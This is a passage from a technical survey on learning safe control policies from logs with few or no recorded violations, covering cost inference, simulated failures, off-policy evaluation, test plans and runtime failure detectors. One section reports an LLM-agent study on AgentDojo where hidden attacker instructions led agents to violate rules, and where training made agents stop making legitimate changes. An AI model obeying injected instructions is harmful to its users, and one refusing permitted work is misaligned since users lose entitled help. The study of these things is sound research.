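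False violations could raise the real cost. If the networks wrongly predict that many safe states lead to a hazard, the feasible value function marks almost every state as infeasible. FISOR then ignores reward and favours the actions with the lowest predicted violation. When those predictions are mostly error, its choice of action is close to random.

One step was probably enough on this benchmark because deleting the unsafe data still left many approaches to hazards in the logs. A log from operators who intervene early would be harder to learn from, because its last recorded states could lie several steps from any flagged zone. PROCO would then need accurate predictions over the same distances at which its navigation models failed.

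### A guarantee about values, not about behaviour

Xue and colleagues also offer a theorem that assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. For every state in the log, adding PROCO either leaves V_h at least as high as before or makes it positive. They conclude that PROCO cannot make a policy less safe by underestimating danger, and that even with an inaccurate model the policy will be no less safe than without PROCO.

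The reasoning is that PROCO adds only simulated violations, which have positive values if γ is large enough, and that adding positive values to the examples should not turn a positive V_h negative. But the proof treats reverse expectile regression as if it estimated a *quantile* (the value below which a given share of the examples lies), and expectiles and quantiles respond differently to changes in the examples.

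Suppose a state has two equally common actions, with Q_h values of −0.1 and 1. With τ = 0.9, V_h is 0.01, so the state counts as infeasible. If the second value falls to 0.5, which is still positive, V_h falls to −0.04 and the state counts as feasible. The proof rules out such a change of sign, which is correct for a quantile but not for V_h. This gap in the proof matters mainly for logs that already contain violations. In a log without any, V_h starts at its lowest value everywhere and can only rise.

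Even a correct theorem about V_h would not settle how the policy behaves. Higher values change which recorded actions the policy imitates, and the new mixture can be less safe than the old one. In the main experiments, the cost fell in 48 of the 51 combinations of method and task and rose in these three:

| Method and task | Cost without PROCO | Cost with PROCO |
|---|---|---|
| LSPC on Hopper | 2.19 | 5.86 |
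| LSPC on Walker2d | 0.00 | 2.08 |
| CAPS on Walker2d | 0.39 | 2.83 |

The Hopper result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.20, so a single bad run could account for much of it. The evidence on Walker2d is stronger because two methods went from safe to unsafe on that task. This may be because the cautious cost function also flags speeds somewhat below the limit. Without PROCO, LSPC ran steadily without exceeding the limit and had a reward of 0.80. With PROCO, its reward fell to 0.50, and trying to avoid the flagged speeds may have replaced a steady gait with a less predictable one.

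If the original policy already stays safe, the theorem doesn't show that the policy learned with PROCO will too, so an operator cannot assume that adding PROCO is harmless.

### Imagining failures while still collecting data

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, also train on simulated failures, but their method continues to act in the real environment. "Dyna-style" refers to an older design in which a learned model supplies simulated experience for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Their version, Dyna-SAuR, needs a definition of failure and some initial data. It then repeats a cycle:

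1. Train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, and measure how uncertain they are because of missing data.
2. Train a safety filter entirely on simulated runs. It earns 1 for every safe step and loses 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, if it enters a failure state or leaves the region where the networks are sufficiently certain.
3. Let a control policy act in the real environment for 40,000 steps. If the filter rejects an action, it substitutes the nearest action that it allows.
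4. Add the new data to the log and start again with retrained networks, a new filter and a new policy.

This method penalises uncertainty, as does UNISafe, the filter for camera-guided robots. It could therefore reject the 6 m state at the end of the cable run without needing a safety margin or a five-step prediction. PROCO doesn't penalise uncertainty. If its five networks' predictions disagree but none is a flagged state, it discards the rollout.

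Dyna-SAuR also limits the length of a simulation based on the model's accuracy. It stops a run when the run's accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold. It doesn't count this stop as a failure, much as a time limit shouldn't count as a true terminal state.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In the first, a cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track while balancing a pole. In the second, a two-legged robot had to walk without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, and at most one failure per training run on the cart task. Its final performance matched or exceeded that of the other safety methods, although an algorithm without safety measures earned more reward.

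They also checked whether the networks' predictions were accurate where the networks were certain. On two slices of the cart's state space, they compared predictions with the true next states on a grid of 81 × 81 points, using 32 actions at each point. Every prediction in the region where the networks were certain had an error below 0.01. The region where they were accurate was considerably larger, so the filter was more cautious than necessary. This tests accuracy more directly than PROCO's held-back data does, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state and try any action.

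The method trains its first filter before it collects any data of its own, so that stage could in principle run on a fixed log. Eisele and colleagues say that data from any behaviour policy could replace their initial data, but theirs was unusually varied because they added noise to a stabilising controller and replaced every second action with a random one. They collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walking robot, all without safety constraints.

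A cautious operator's log would seldom contain so many different actions in the same states. The certain region would therefore be small, and the filter might allow little beyond the recorded behaviour. Dyna-SAuR can enlarge that region by collecting more data, but the walking robot's performance still stopped improving in its tests, and Eisele and colleagues identify exploration in high-dimensional systems as a limitation. A purely offline method could not collect more data, so it would have to keep its first filter.

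## Using a small number of recorded violations

A recorded violation shows where a real run went wrong, without requiring a written rule or a simulator. But the data usually marks the violation in a single row, which may come long after the mistake. In the car's late run, the marked row is row 17, although the crash became unavoidable in row 3.

A cost value function can propagate that cost back to row 3 through its recursion, but recorded rescues from the same states can reduce the propagated cost to almost zero. The alternative is to identify directly which earlier steps made the violation likely and assign them some of the cost before training any value function.

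### One stop label per episode

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, assume a supervisor who stops each unsafe episode at its first violation and records nothing else about safety. A stopped episode has a total cost of 1 and any other episode has a total cost of 0. Their method, RCI, spreads that single number over the episode:

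1. Train an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, to predict an episode's total cost.
2. Apply it to every prefix of each episode: the first step, the first two steps, and so on.
3. Charge each step the amount by which it changed the prediction.
4. Add any difference between the final prediction and the true total to the last step.
5. Train an ordinary constrained algorithm on the new costs. Gelo and colleagues use BCQ-Lagrangian.

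In symbols, with Ĉₜ for the prediction after step t and Ĉ = 0 before the first step, the new cost is

c̃ₜ = Ĉₜ − Ĉₜ₋₁,  plus C − Ĉ_T at the last step T,

where C is the true total.

Suppose the car holds its speed for five steps from 12 m, and the operator stops it at 7 m. The predictions below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Distance at the start | Prediction after the step | Change | New cost |
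|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 11 m | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10 m | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 9 m | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 8 m | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

The new costs still add up to 1, but half of that total is now assigned to step 3, when the car passes the last point from which it could have stopped.

The total is always C, whatever the LSTM predicts, because every prediction except the last is added once and subtracted once, and the correction replaces the last one with C. If the LSTM learned nothing and always output 0, the whole cost would stay on the last step and RCI would return the original log.

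Some of the new costs can be negative. If a driver holds the speed for two steps and then brakes in time, the predictions might be 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0 and 0. The costs are then 0.10, 0.10, −0.15, −0.05 and 0, which add up to 0, as they should for a safe episode.

Gelo and colleagues prove that every policy has the same expected total cost before and after this change, so the same policies meet the limit and the same policy is best. The proof assumes undiscounted costs. With γ = 0.99, moving cost to earlier steps raises the discounted total, from 0.961 to 0.978 in the five-step example. That increase is small, but a cost moved 100 steps earlier counts 2.7 times as much. In practice, the change helps train the cost value function because the cost signal appears close to the mistake and doesn't have to propagate back from the end of the run.

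### Highway driving and a robot arm

The experiments used two simulators. In the first, a car drives along a highway and violates the constraint if it comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the second, a robot arm with seven joints reaches for a target and must stay out of a spherical hazard zone. Gelo and colleagues generated 5,000 episodes for each simulator with policies trained only to maximize reward. For the main highway test, they mixed equal parts of such episodes and random driving.

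The experiments compared RCI with three versions of the same algorithm: one that ignored cost, one that used the original stop labels, and one that used a classifier to estimate how dangerous each step was. RCI reduced the violation rate roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, its reward did not differ significantly from that of the version that ignored cost (p = 0.35), but there were so few training runs that a real loss of reward could easily have gone undetected.

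Maps of the learned costs suggest why RCI did better. With the original labels, the estimated cost was high only at the point of violation and close to zero even in states dangerously near other vehicles. With RCI, it rose gradually in the states leading up to a violation.

Stricter cost budgets produced less useful behaviour. Under the strictest budget, the car kept a large distance from other vehicles and left the highway. Gelo and colleagues tried five budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so choosing the budget also relied on the simulator.

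They also damaged the highway labels in two ways. In one test they moved each stop label by up to 15 steps in either direction. In the other they reversed the labels of a random 20% of episodes, so that some unsafe episodes counted as safe and some safe ones were given a stop label at a random step. RCI's violation rate rose less than the rates of the other two methods that used the labels. This matters in practice because a human supervisor's reaction time alone would shift the labels.

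None of these tests used a small number of violations. The highway policies drove aggressively and collided often, so the LSTM had many stopped episodes to learn from. With only five such episodes, it might memorise them and recognise each from its opening state. Its prediction would then jump to 1 at the first step, and the whole cost would be assigned to that step.

Gelo and colleagues also acknowledge that the LSTM finds correlations rather than causes, a limit that more data would not necessarily remove. Suppose the car's one reckless driver always uses the left lane of the test track while everyone else keeps to the right. The prediction would jump when a car entered the left lane, and RCI would attribute the violation to the lane instead of the late braking.

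RCI could still work with a log that contains no accidents if recorded interventions served as stop labels. If nobody intervened either, every total is 0, so there is nothing for RCI to spread.

### A few bad episodes beside a large log

Sometimes the data doesn't mark when a violation happened, but a person can identify whole episodes that went badly. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a small set of these *non-preferred* episodes and a much larger log without reward or cost labels. The method assumes that the large log mostly shows good task performance with varying degrees of safety, so a policy can learn the task by imitation.

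OSIL infers a cost between 0 and 1 for each step by comparing fragments of five steps. It draws one fragment from a bad episode and one from the large log, adds up their estimated costs C_bad and C_log (with a discount), and computes

p = exp(C_bad) / (exp(C_bad) + exp(C_log)).

Training pushes p towards 1. For example, p is 0.88 when the totals are 3 and 1. Raising the cost of a step that is equally common in both sets raises both totals, so on average it does not bring p closer to 1. Training therefore mainly raises the cost of steps that are more common in the bad episodes. A second training term gives steps from the same fragment similar internal representations, which helps spread the cost to neighbouring steps. Without this term, the learned policies had higher costs overall, although not on the Swimmer task.

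OSIL then learns a cost value function from these estimates. It trains the policy to imitate the large log while reducing the estimated cost from the starting states.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on three velocity tasks and three navigation tasks from the DSRL benchmark, using 50 bad episodes per task. Averaged over the tasks, OSIL was safer than the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8, and about as safe as a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true rewards and costs. The estimated episode costs matched the true ones well on Walker2d, Ant and the harder Point Circle task, but only partly on the other three.

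Further tests on Point Circle reduced the number of bad episodes from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. Safety declined gradually, but OSIL outperformed the other methods at every size. Mislabelling some of the 50 episodes had a similar effect. OSIL still did best with 20% wrong labels, and its results continued to worsen as the share rose to 50%.

The type of bad episode mattered too. When the examples combined high cost with low reward, none of the methods learned a safer policy on either task tested. An agent can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still, circling or heading in the wrong direction, and a small set of examples can't cover them all. For the car, five crashes at full speed would probably be more useful than five unrelated mishaps.

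### Comparing averages over many fragments

A fragment from a bad episode may be safe, because even a reckless driver drives normally most of the time. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran) reduces this problem by comparing groups of fragments, called bags. A bag's score is the average estimated cost of its fragments, and training pushes the score of a bag from bad episodes above that of a bag from the large log.

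Their argument for large bags is that a bag from the log should contain at least one good episode, which lowers its average. If a share α of the logged episodes is good, a bag of K episodes contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

If only 5% of episodes are good, a single draw has a 5% chance of being a good episode, but a bag of 128 has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one. This calculation applies to whole episodes. With fragments, the benefit comes from averaging, because a few safe fragments hardly change the mean of 128.

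SafeMIL then clones the behaviour in the large log, giving less weight to episodes with higher estimated costs. The tests used 50 bad episodes and 200 unlabelled ones. The longer version of the paper, *SafeMIL* (2025), gives the results for each task. The cost figures in the table show how much the cost per episode exceeds that of COptiDICE trained with true rewards and costs, so zero does not mean zero violations. The middle column shows the best of three other methods that also learn from the bad episodes.

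| Task | Cloning the log | Best other method | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d velocity | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer velocity | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant velocity | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point Goal, easier | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point Button, easier | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |
| Point Circle, harder | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |

SafeMIL did very well on the velocity tasks, where a single step is enough to show that a robot is going too fast. On Point Button it was no safer than plain cloning, and on Point Circle a simpler method based on preferences was much safer. Larger bags clearly helped on Swimmer, up to a certain size, but made little difference on Point Goal.

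Both sets of experiments had few labels but many violations. OSIL's large logs had average costs of 39 to 130 per episode, and SafeMIL's unlabelled episodes included many with high costs. A violation-free log could make the comparison easier, because every logged episode would be safer than every bad one. But if the log also contains many cable runs, rushing at the wall would appear in both the log and the recorded crashes. The estimated cost would then concentrate on the last few metres, which only the crashes contain, and the states where the danger began would look normal.

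### Restoring part of the benchmark's violations

Xue and colleagues restored 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the deleted unsafe data to the logs of their 17 tasks, then trained FISOR with and without PROCO. When violations were scarce, FISOR was much safer with PROCO. Using PROCO became a real trade-off only when all the unsafe data was restored, because FISOR was then safer with PROCO but earned somewhat less reward.

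They repeated the 10% setting with three random selections. Costs are per episode divided by 10, with a limit of 1.

| Unsafe data restored | FISOR: cost | FISOR: reward | With PROCO: cost | With PROCO: reward | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 15 |
| 10%, first selection | 6.89 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 10%, second selection | 6.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 11 |
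| 10%, third selection | 7.05 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 11 |

Restoring violations to the log made FISOR alone somewhat safer. With PROCO, it made the policies slightly less safe, and the cost rose moderately as Xue and colleagues restored more violations. They suggest that the policy, which trains on the log, was imitating some of the restored unsafe actions.

The choice of the 10% hardly affected the averages but did affect results on individual tasks. On the easier Car Button task, FISOR's cost was 15.25, 15.64 or 20.97, depending on the selection. PROCO met the cost limit on the same task with two selections (0.51 and 0.79) and narrowly exceeded it with the third (1.03). Xue and colleagues attribute PROCO's stable averages to its large supply of simulated violations, which reduces the influence of the recorded ones.

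An operator with only a handful of recorded accidents shouldn't expect the same stability. The benchmark's logs contain so many violations that a random tenth of the unsafe data probably has thousands of steps and is likely to include every common type of hazard. Five accidents might all involve the same wall, and the algorithm would then learn nothing from them about other hazards, such as a van parked beside the track.

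### Violations as examples of what not to do

A policy can also learn directly from a violation, as an example to avoid. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) compares this approach with leaving violations out of the training data. The agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and each trains on its own recorded runs. A program derived from written rules checks whether each action is allowed.

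The main test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads. An agent can complete its task and still commit a violation by obeying the attacker, as happened in 71 of the 570 successful training runs.

Yu first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own successful, compliant runs. In further versions, Yu added *preference training*, which makes a chosen run more probable relative to a rejected one, and varied which runs were used as the rejected examples.

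| Training | Runs with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Compliant successes only | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Plus failures without violations as negatives | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Plus any failures as negatives | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Plus violating runs as negatives | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Training on every successful run gave a violation rate of 30.8%, and leaving out the runs with violations lowered it only slightly. Using the runs with violations as negatives in preference training lowered it much further. When the negatives were failed runs without violations, preference training had no such effect, which shows that the violations themselves were responsible for the reduction.

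The full method used only 113 pairs of runs, and a single training run with 28 pairs reduced the violation rate from 29.5% to 17.3%. Yu normally ended each negative example at the forbidden action, which also seemed to help. Ending it at a random point instead raised the violation rate from 9.2% to 16.9%. But that test also used one training run, and on the tasks that every version completed without technical errors, the uncertainty range for the difference reached zero.

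The result was very different on the airline tasks from another benchmark, τ²-bench, where filtering successful runs for compliance removed almost none of them. In these tasks, the agent handles bookings, and a run succeeds if the final database matches the expected one. A forbidden change usually causes a mismatch, so successful runs almost always comply with the rules. With the checker active, only 1 of 152 successful runs contained a violation, compared with 10 of 189 without it.

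Adding violating runs as negative examples made the agent stop changing the database, with no changes in 60 test runs. Its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%, and all the remaining successes were on tasks that needed no change. The negative examples consisted largely of the same kinds of change that the tasks required, so the agent learned to avoid making changes at all rather than only when they were forbidden.

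The AgentDojo agent had a milder form of this problem. In the travel tasks, it stopped creating calendar events, including legitimate ones, and completed none of the tasks that required a change. Yu concludes that training can identify the boundary between permitted and forbidden uses of a restricted action only if the data contains both, and finds that even this is not always enough.

The same condition applies to the car: the log must include fast approaches in which the driver braked in time, as well as those that ended in a crash. If every fast approach in the log ended in a crash, negative examples would teach the car to drive slowly everywhere.

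### Train on them or hold them out

Developers can use a few recorded violations to train a cost function or to test it, but a violation used in training no longer provides an independent test. Which use is better depends mainly on whether someone can write down the safety rule.

If a written rule exists, the violations are more useful at first as a test. The rule already gives a general idea of what is dangerous, and a recorded violation can reveal what it leaves out, as Xue and colleagues' held-out unsafe samples did for the Walker2d speed sensor. The usefulness of this test depends heavily on the number of samples. If a cost function misses 2% of violations, 100 independent samples have an 87% chance of including at least one that it misses, but five have only a 10% chance.

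A function that flags every recorded violation could still miss up to 3% of violations if the data contains 100 separate accidents, or up to 45% if it contains five, by the formula behind the rule of three. Five accidents can reveal a serious omission, such as a rule that leaves out the parked van, but they are too few to establish that the function is reliable.

Without a written rule, the operator has to train on the violations, because nothing else in the log identifies the danger. The operator can still get a rough check by leaving out one violation at a time, training the cost estimate on the others, and seeing whether it flags the events that led to the one left out. With five violations, this means training five times. The final version can then be trained on all five.

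After a written cost function has passed its check, the same violations can be added to the data used to train the cost value function. That data should include the steps leading up to each accident, so that the recursion can carry the cost back to them. The violations should stay out of the data that the policy imitates. If the cost function later changes, the old violations can still be used to test whether it catches known accidents, but an independent estimate of what it misses will require new ones.

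## Testing the policy before and during deployment

Developers can use recorded violations to test a cost function, but not to test a policy that will act differently from whoever produced the log. They have to run the policy, first in a simulator and then under supervision, because every policy would get a perfect safety score on a log with no violations.

### Why every policy looks safe on paper

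*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy collected. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes the classical method, *importance sampling*, which corrects for the difference between the two policies by reweighting the data. For whole episodes, the estimated cost is

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ wᵢCᵢ,

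where Cᵢ is the recorded cost of episode i. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy took them.

Suppose the log holds 500 careful runs and 500 cable runs. At 12 m, the recorded drivers braked in half the runs and held their speed in the other half, and each then stuck with that choice. An episode that the new policy would always reproduce therefore has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2.

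| New policy at 12 m | Weight of a careful run | Weight of a cable run | Estimated cost | Real cost without the cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brakes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always holds its speed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate is zero for both policies because every weight multiplies a recorded cost of zero. The standard error is also zero, so the estimate looks exact even for a policy that crashes every time.

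*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) analyses an estimator that reweights individual steps by how often each policy visits them. It concludes that adding more episodes from the behaviour policy alone may not bring the estimate to the true value. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that if the log doesn't cover the new policy's actions at all, the resulting bias can be impossible to remove.

Some estimators divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If no recorded episode matches the new policy, the result is 0/0 and the software must return a default value. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) uses 1/2 in its experiments, a convention that provides no evidence about the new policy.

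If the data contains a few violations, the estimate can be non-zero, but it is still unreliable. Suppose the new policy always does something that the old driver did in only one of 1,000 recorded runs. That run gets a weight of 1,000, so the estimated crash rate is 100% if it ended in a crash and 0% if it didn't.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Recent work on rare harmful events has used importance sampling successfully, but on new runs chosen to make failures more common. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for one robot, Go2. At that rate, ordinary testing would produce about one failure every 2,800 runs. The paper tests critical scenarios more often than they occur and gives those results less weight to compensate. Every scenario still has some chance of being drawn,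 so none is left out of the estimate.

The same idea works for language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a substitute model and reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce harmful ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the substitute rarely produces a kind of harm that the original produces. These methods can estimate risk before harm occurs in deployment, but they require running the system, so a fixed log isn't enough.

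### How the cost limit decides the verdict

The choice of cost limit can affect whether a policy passes its test runs. Xue and colleagues use a limit of 10 per episode, although their stated aim is zero, while Haroon and Fleming allow 20 or 25. On the easier Point Goal task, Haroon and Fleming's clone of whole safe episodes had a cost of 12.6, which is within their limits but above 10. On the easier Car Goal task, the plain clone that Xue and colleagues trained had a cost of 21.5 per episode, which fails under their limit but would pass under a limit of 25.

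Applying all three standards to the published averages gives these counts of safe tasks:

| Method | Tasks tested | Cost of zero | At most 10 | At most 20 or 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning whole safe episodes | 15 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Haroon and Fleming's filter | 15 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Plain cloning of safe-only data | 17 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 17 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 17 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
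| FISOR with PROCO | 17 | 2 | 15 | 16 |

LSPC with PROCO looks mediocre under one limit and nearly as good as FISOR with PROCO under another, although its behaviour is the same. For the PROCO methods, the zero column uses costs rounded to two decimals, so even its entries don't prove that no violation occurred.

A policy can also meet the cost limit on average but exceed it in many episodes, because the average doesn't show how the cost is distributed. A mean of 10 over 20 episodes could come from ten violating steps in every episode or from 200 in a single one. Haroon and Fleming counted the episodes that went over the limit. Pooled over their 15 tasks, the upper bound on the share of such episodes, at 90% confidence, was 22% for their filter, 24% for cloning whole safe episodes, and 63% for cloning everything.

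For a hard constraint, the share of episodes with any violation is more useful than the average cost. The average cost then shows how bad the violations were.

### A test plan

The plan below assumes a simulator accurate enough to expose gross errors in the policy. An unsafe policy can pass tests in a simulator that models braking incorrectly, so supervised trials on the real system have to follow.

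**1. Fix the policy, the limit and the number of episodes in advance.** Choosing the best of several policies on the test episodes uses up those episodes, and a new policy needs new ones. By the rule of three, 60 clean episodes still leave an upper bound of about 5% on the violation rate. That is as many as Xue and colleagues ran for each method and task. Gelo and colleagues used 1,000 episodes in their tests with damaged labels, which would bring the bound for a clean record down to 0.3%. The numbers needed for 95% confidence are:

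| Violation rate to rule out | Episodes if all are clean | Episodes if one has a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The tester should choose a column beforehand. Adding episodes after a violation until the numbers look acceptable invalidates the calculation.

**2. Some episodes should start near the boundary of the feasible set.** If every test begins 100 m from the wall, a policy that brakes early is never tested at 10 m/s from 11 m away. At that speed the car can just stop in 10 m, so useful starting points lie between about 10.5 and 13 m. At 8 m/s the boundary is at 6.4 m, so the starts should be closer. Every policy crashes from starts closer than the boundary, so those tests can only compare impact speeds.

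For most robots nobody has a formula for the boundary, but a simulator can locate it approximately. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies a robot policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction. The paper restores saved states from failed runs and tries four continuations from each, with some randomness in the actions. The last state from which any continuation succeeds marks the point of no return.

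Whether a state counts as recoverable depends on what the robot is allowed to try. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) ran 128,340 such continuations. In one setting, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state from which the policy was likely to recover by carrying on. Adding a scripted manoeuvre, in which the robot paused, released any object it was holding and backed away, raised this to 34. A boundary measured with only the policy's own actions can therefore mark states as unrecoverable when a better response would still prevent failure.

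To estimate the failure rate in use, a tester who oversamples hard starts has to weight each run by how often its kind of start occurs in use, divided by how often it occurs in the test. Suppose one real run in 1,000 begins near the boundary, and the tester begins half of 1,000 test runs there. Each of those 500 runs gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of them fail and none of the ordinary runs do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. But 500 ordinary runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 0.6% for ordinary starts, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from those runs.

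**3. Reporting the worst training run and the worst task.** Haroon and Fleming ran 2,000 new episodes for each of their policies. On the easier Point Circle task, the average cost was 21, within the limit of 25. Three of the five training runs had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. An operator deploys only one policy, so an average within the limit doesn't ensure that the deployed policy is. Nobody could have identified the two bad policies from their training data, because the size and purity of the selected data each accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in cost.

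The median helps diagnose such a policy. It was 54 in the worst run, so the policy was unsafe in most episodes. It was 14 in the other bad run, so a minority of very unsafe episodes caused the problem.

**4. Evaluations should report reward beside cost and include a policy that does nothing.** A policy that earns about as much reward as standing still hasn't learned the task. On the drone task where cloning safe episodes had already cut the reward by more than half, Haroon and Fleming's filter reduced it to 42, from 383 originally. They found that their certificate for the training data could not have detected this collapse. CAPS with PROCO had zero cost on three tasks, but on two of them its reward was 0.02 or less, hardly better than the worst recorded run.

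The common failures leave different traces:

| What went wrong | What the results look like |
|---|---|
| The policy copied runs that somebody else had to stop | Clean from ordinary starts, frequent violations from starts near the boundary |
| One training run went badly | Acceptable average, one policy far over the limit |
| The policy is usually safe but sometimes fails badly | Low median, much higher mean |
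| The policy drifts away from the data | Violations become more frequent later in the episode |
| The policy avoids the task | Almost no cost, and no more reward than standing still |

### Alarms calibrated on successful runs

Testing can't cover every situation, so an operator will also want an alarm while the policy is running. Some failure detectors can be trained on successful runs alone, and they score each moment of a new run by how far it departs from those.

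The remaining problem is where to set the threshold. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use conformal prediction, the method that also sets the threshold in some safety filters:

1. Run the policy until there are N successful runs that the detector didn't train on.
2. Record the highest score in each run, and sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
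3. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, take the peak in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. During use, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds that peak.

With 19 runs and α = 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest and setting off the alarm. With only ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1 in 11.

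The "+ 1" counts the new run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary quantile without this correction, and so treats its false-alarm rate as approximate. Other detectors vary the threshold during a run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at each moment to the average score at that moment plus a margin, because some phases of a task normally produce higher scores than others.

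None of this limits how many failures the detector misses. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that such a limit would require failure data. Their detector, FIPER, combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a score for uncertainty about the next actions. The table compares its results with those of Huang and colleagues.

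| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot, camera on the wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Surgical robot, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| FIPER, both scores high, conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| FIPER, both scores high, more sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER, either score high, more sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% |

Moving the camera halved the surgical system's detection rate without increasing false alarms, so monitoring false alarms would not have revealed the drop. The wrist-camera detector's higher detection rate also depends on the kind of failure. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper or freezing the image. The detector caught 98.7% of these, compared with 87.8% of the failures that the policy produced by itself.

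FIPER's conformal band was meant to limit false alarms to between 1% and 10%, depending on the setting, but they averaged 16%. The guarantee covers only runs like the calibration runs, and the tests included changed objects and positions. When Xu, Nguyen and colleagues calibrated detectors on real robots under familiar conditions and then changed the scene, some of the detectors flagged most runs, including successful ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one detector flagged about 60% of successful real-world runs, although its threshold was the 90% quantile of the peak scores from the calibration runs.

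For a policy learned from a violation-free log, only runs that ended safely without help count as successes and belong in the detector's calibration set. If the set also includes cable runs because their recorded cost is zero, the detector learns that approaching the wall at 10 m/s is normal.

### When the alarm comes too late

A car that holds its speed past the 10 m mark can no longer stop, but an anomaly detector has almost nothing abnormal to detect before that point. At 6 m, the scene may look very unfamiliar and the detector's alarm may be correct, but no action can prevent the crash.

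Detection also takes time. With the wrist camera, Huang and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.98 s between the start of a failure and the alarm. At 10 m/s the car covers 9.8 m in that time, so the detectable problem would have to begin almost 20 m from the wall. Training on failures shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it. A monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) was trained on failed runs and caught 99% of simulated failures with 3% false alarms, but its median alarm still came ten steps after the failure began.

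That paper also shows that such a monitor can miss failures when cautious operators stop failing attempts early. On a real robot, where the operator did this, only 9 to 14% of the recorded frames came after the failure had begun. In a task with two cups, the monitor missed all four attempts that failed at the first cup, because they ended before reaching any state it had learned to recognise.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the time of each alarm with the last moment at which the robot could still recover by carrying on. Every real monitor they tested was late in more than half of the cases that had both an alarm and such a moment. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems, because an alarm at a random moment was late in about 73% of cases in some of their settings. The chance to recover often disappeared early, at a median of step 44 out of 220 in one setting.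 All the failures were timeouts, not collisions.

False alarms also waste time by causing unnecessary resets. The researchers chose thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, but on new runs the rate was about 7% for one simple monitor and 26.5% for a learned one. With failures in 14% of runs, even a detector that caught every failure instantly would waste more time than it saved if it raised false alarms on more than about 3% of successful runs. This calculation includes only time and resets, and preventing an injury would justify many more interruptions.

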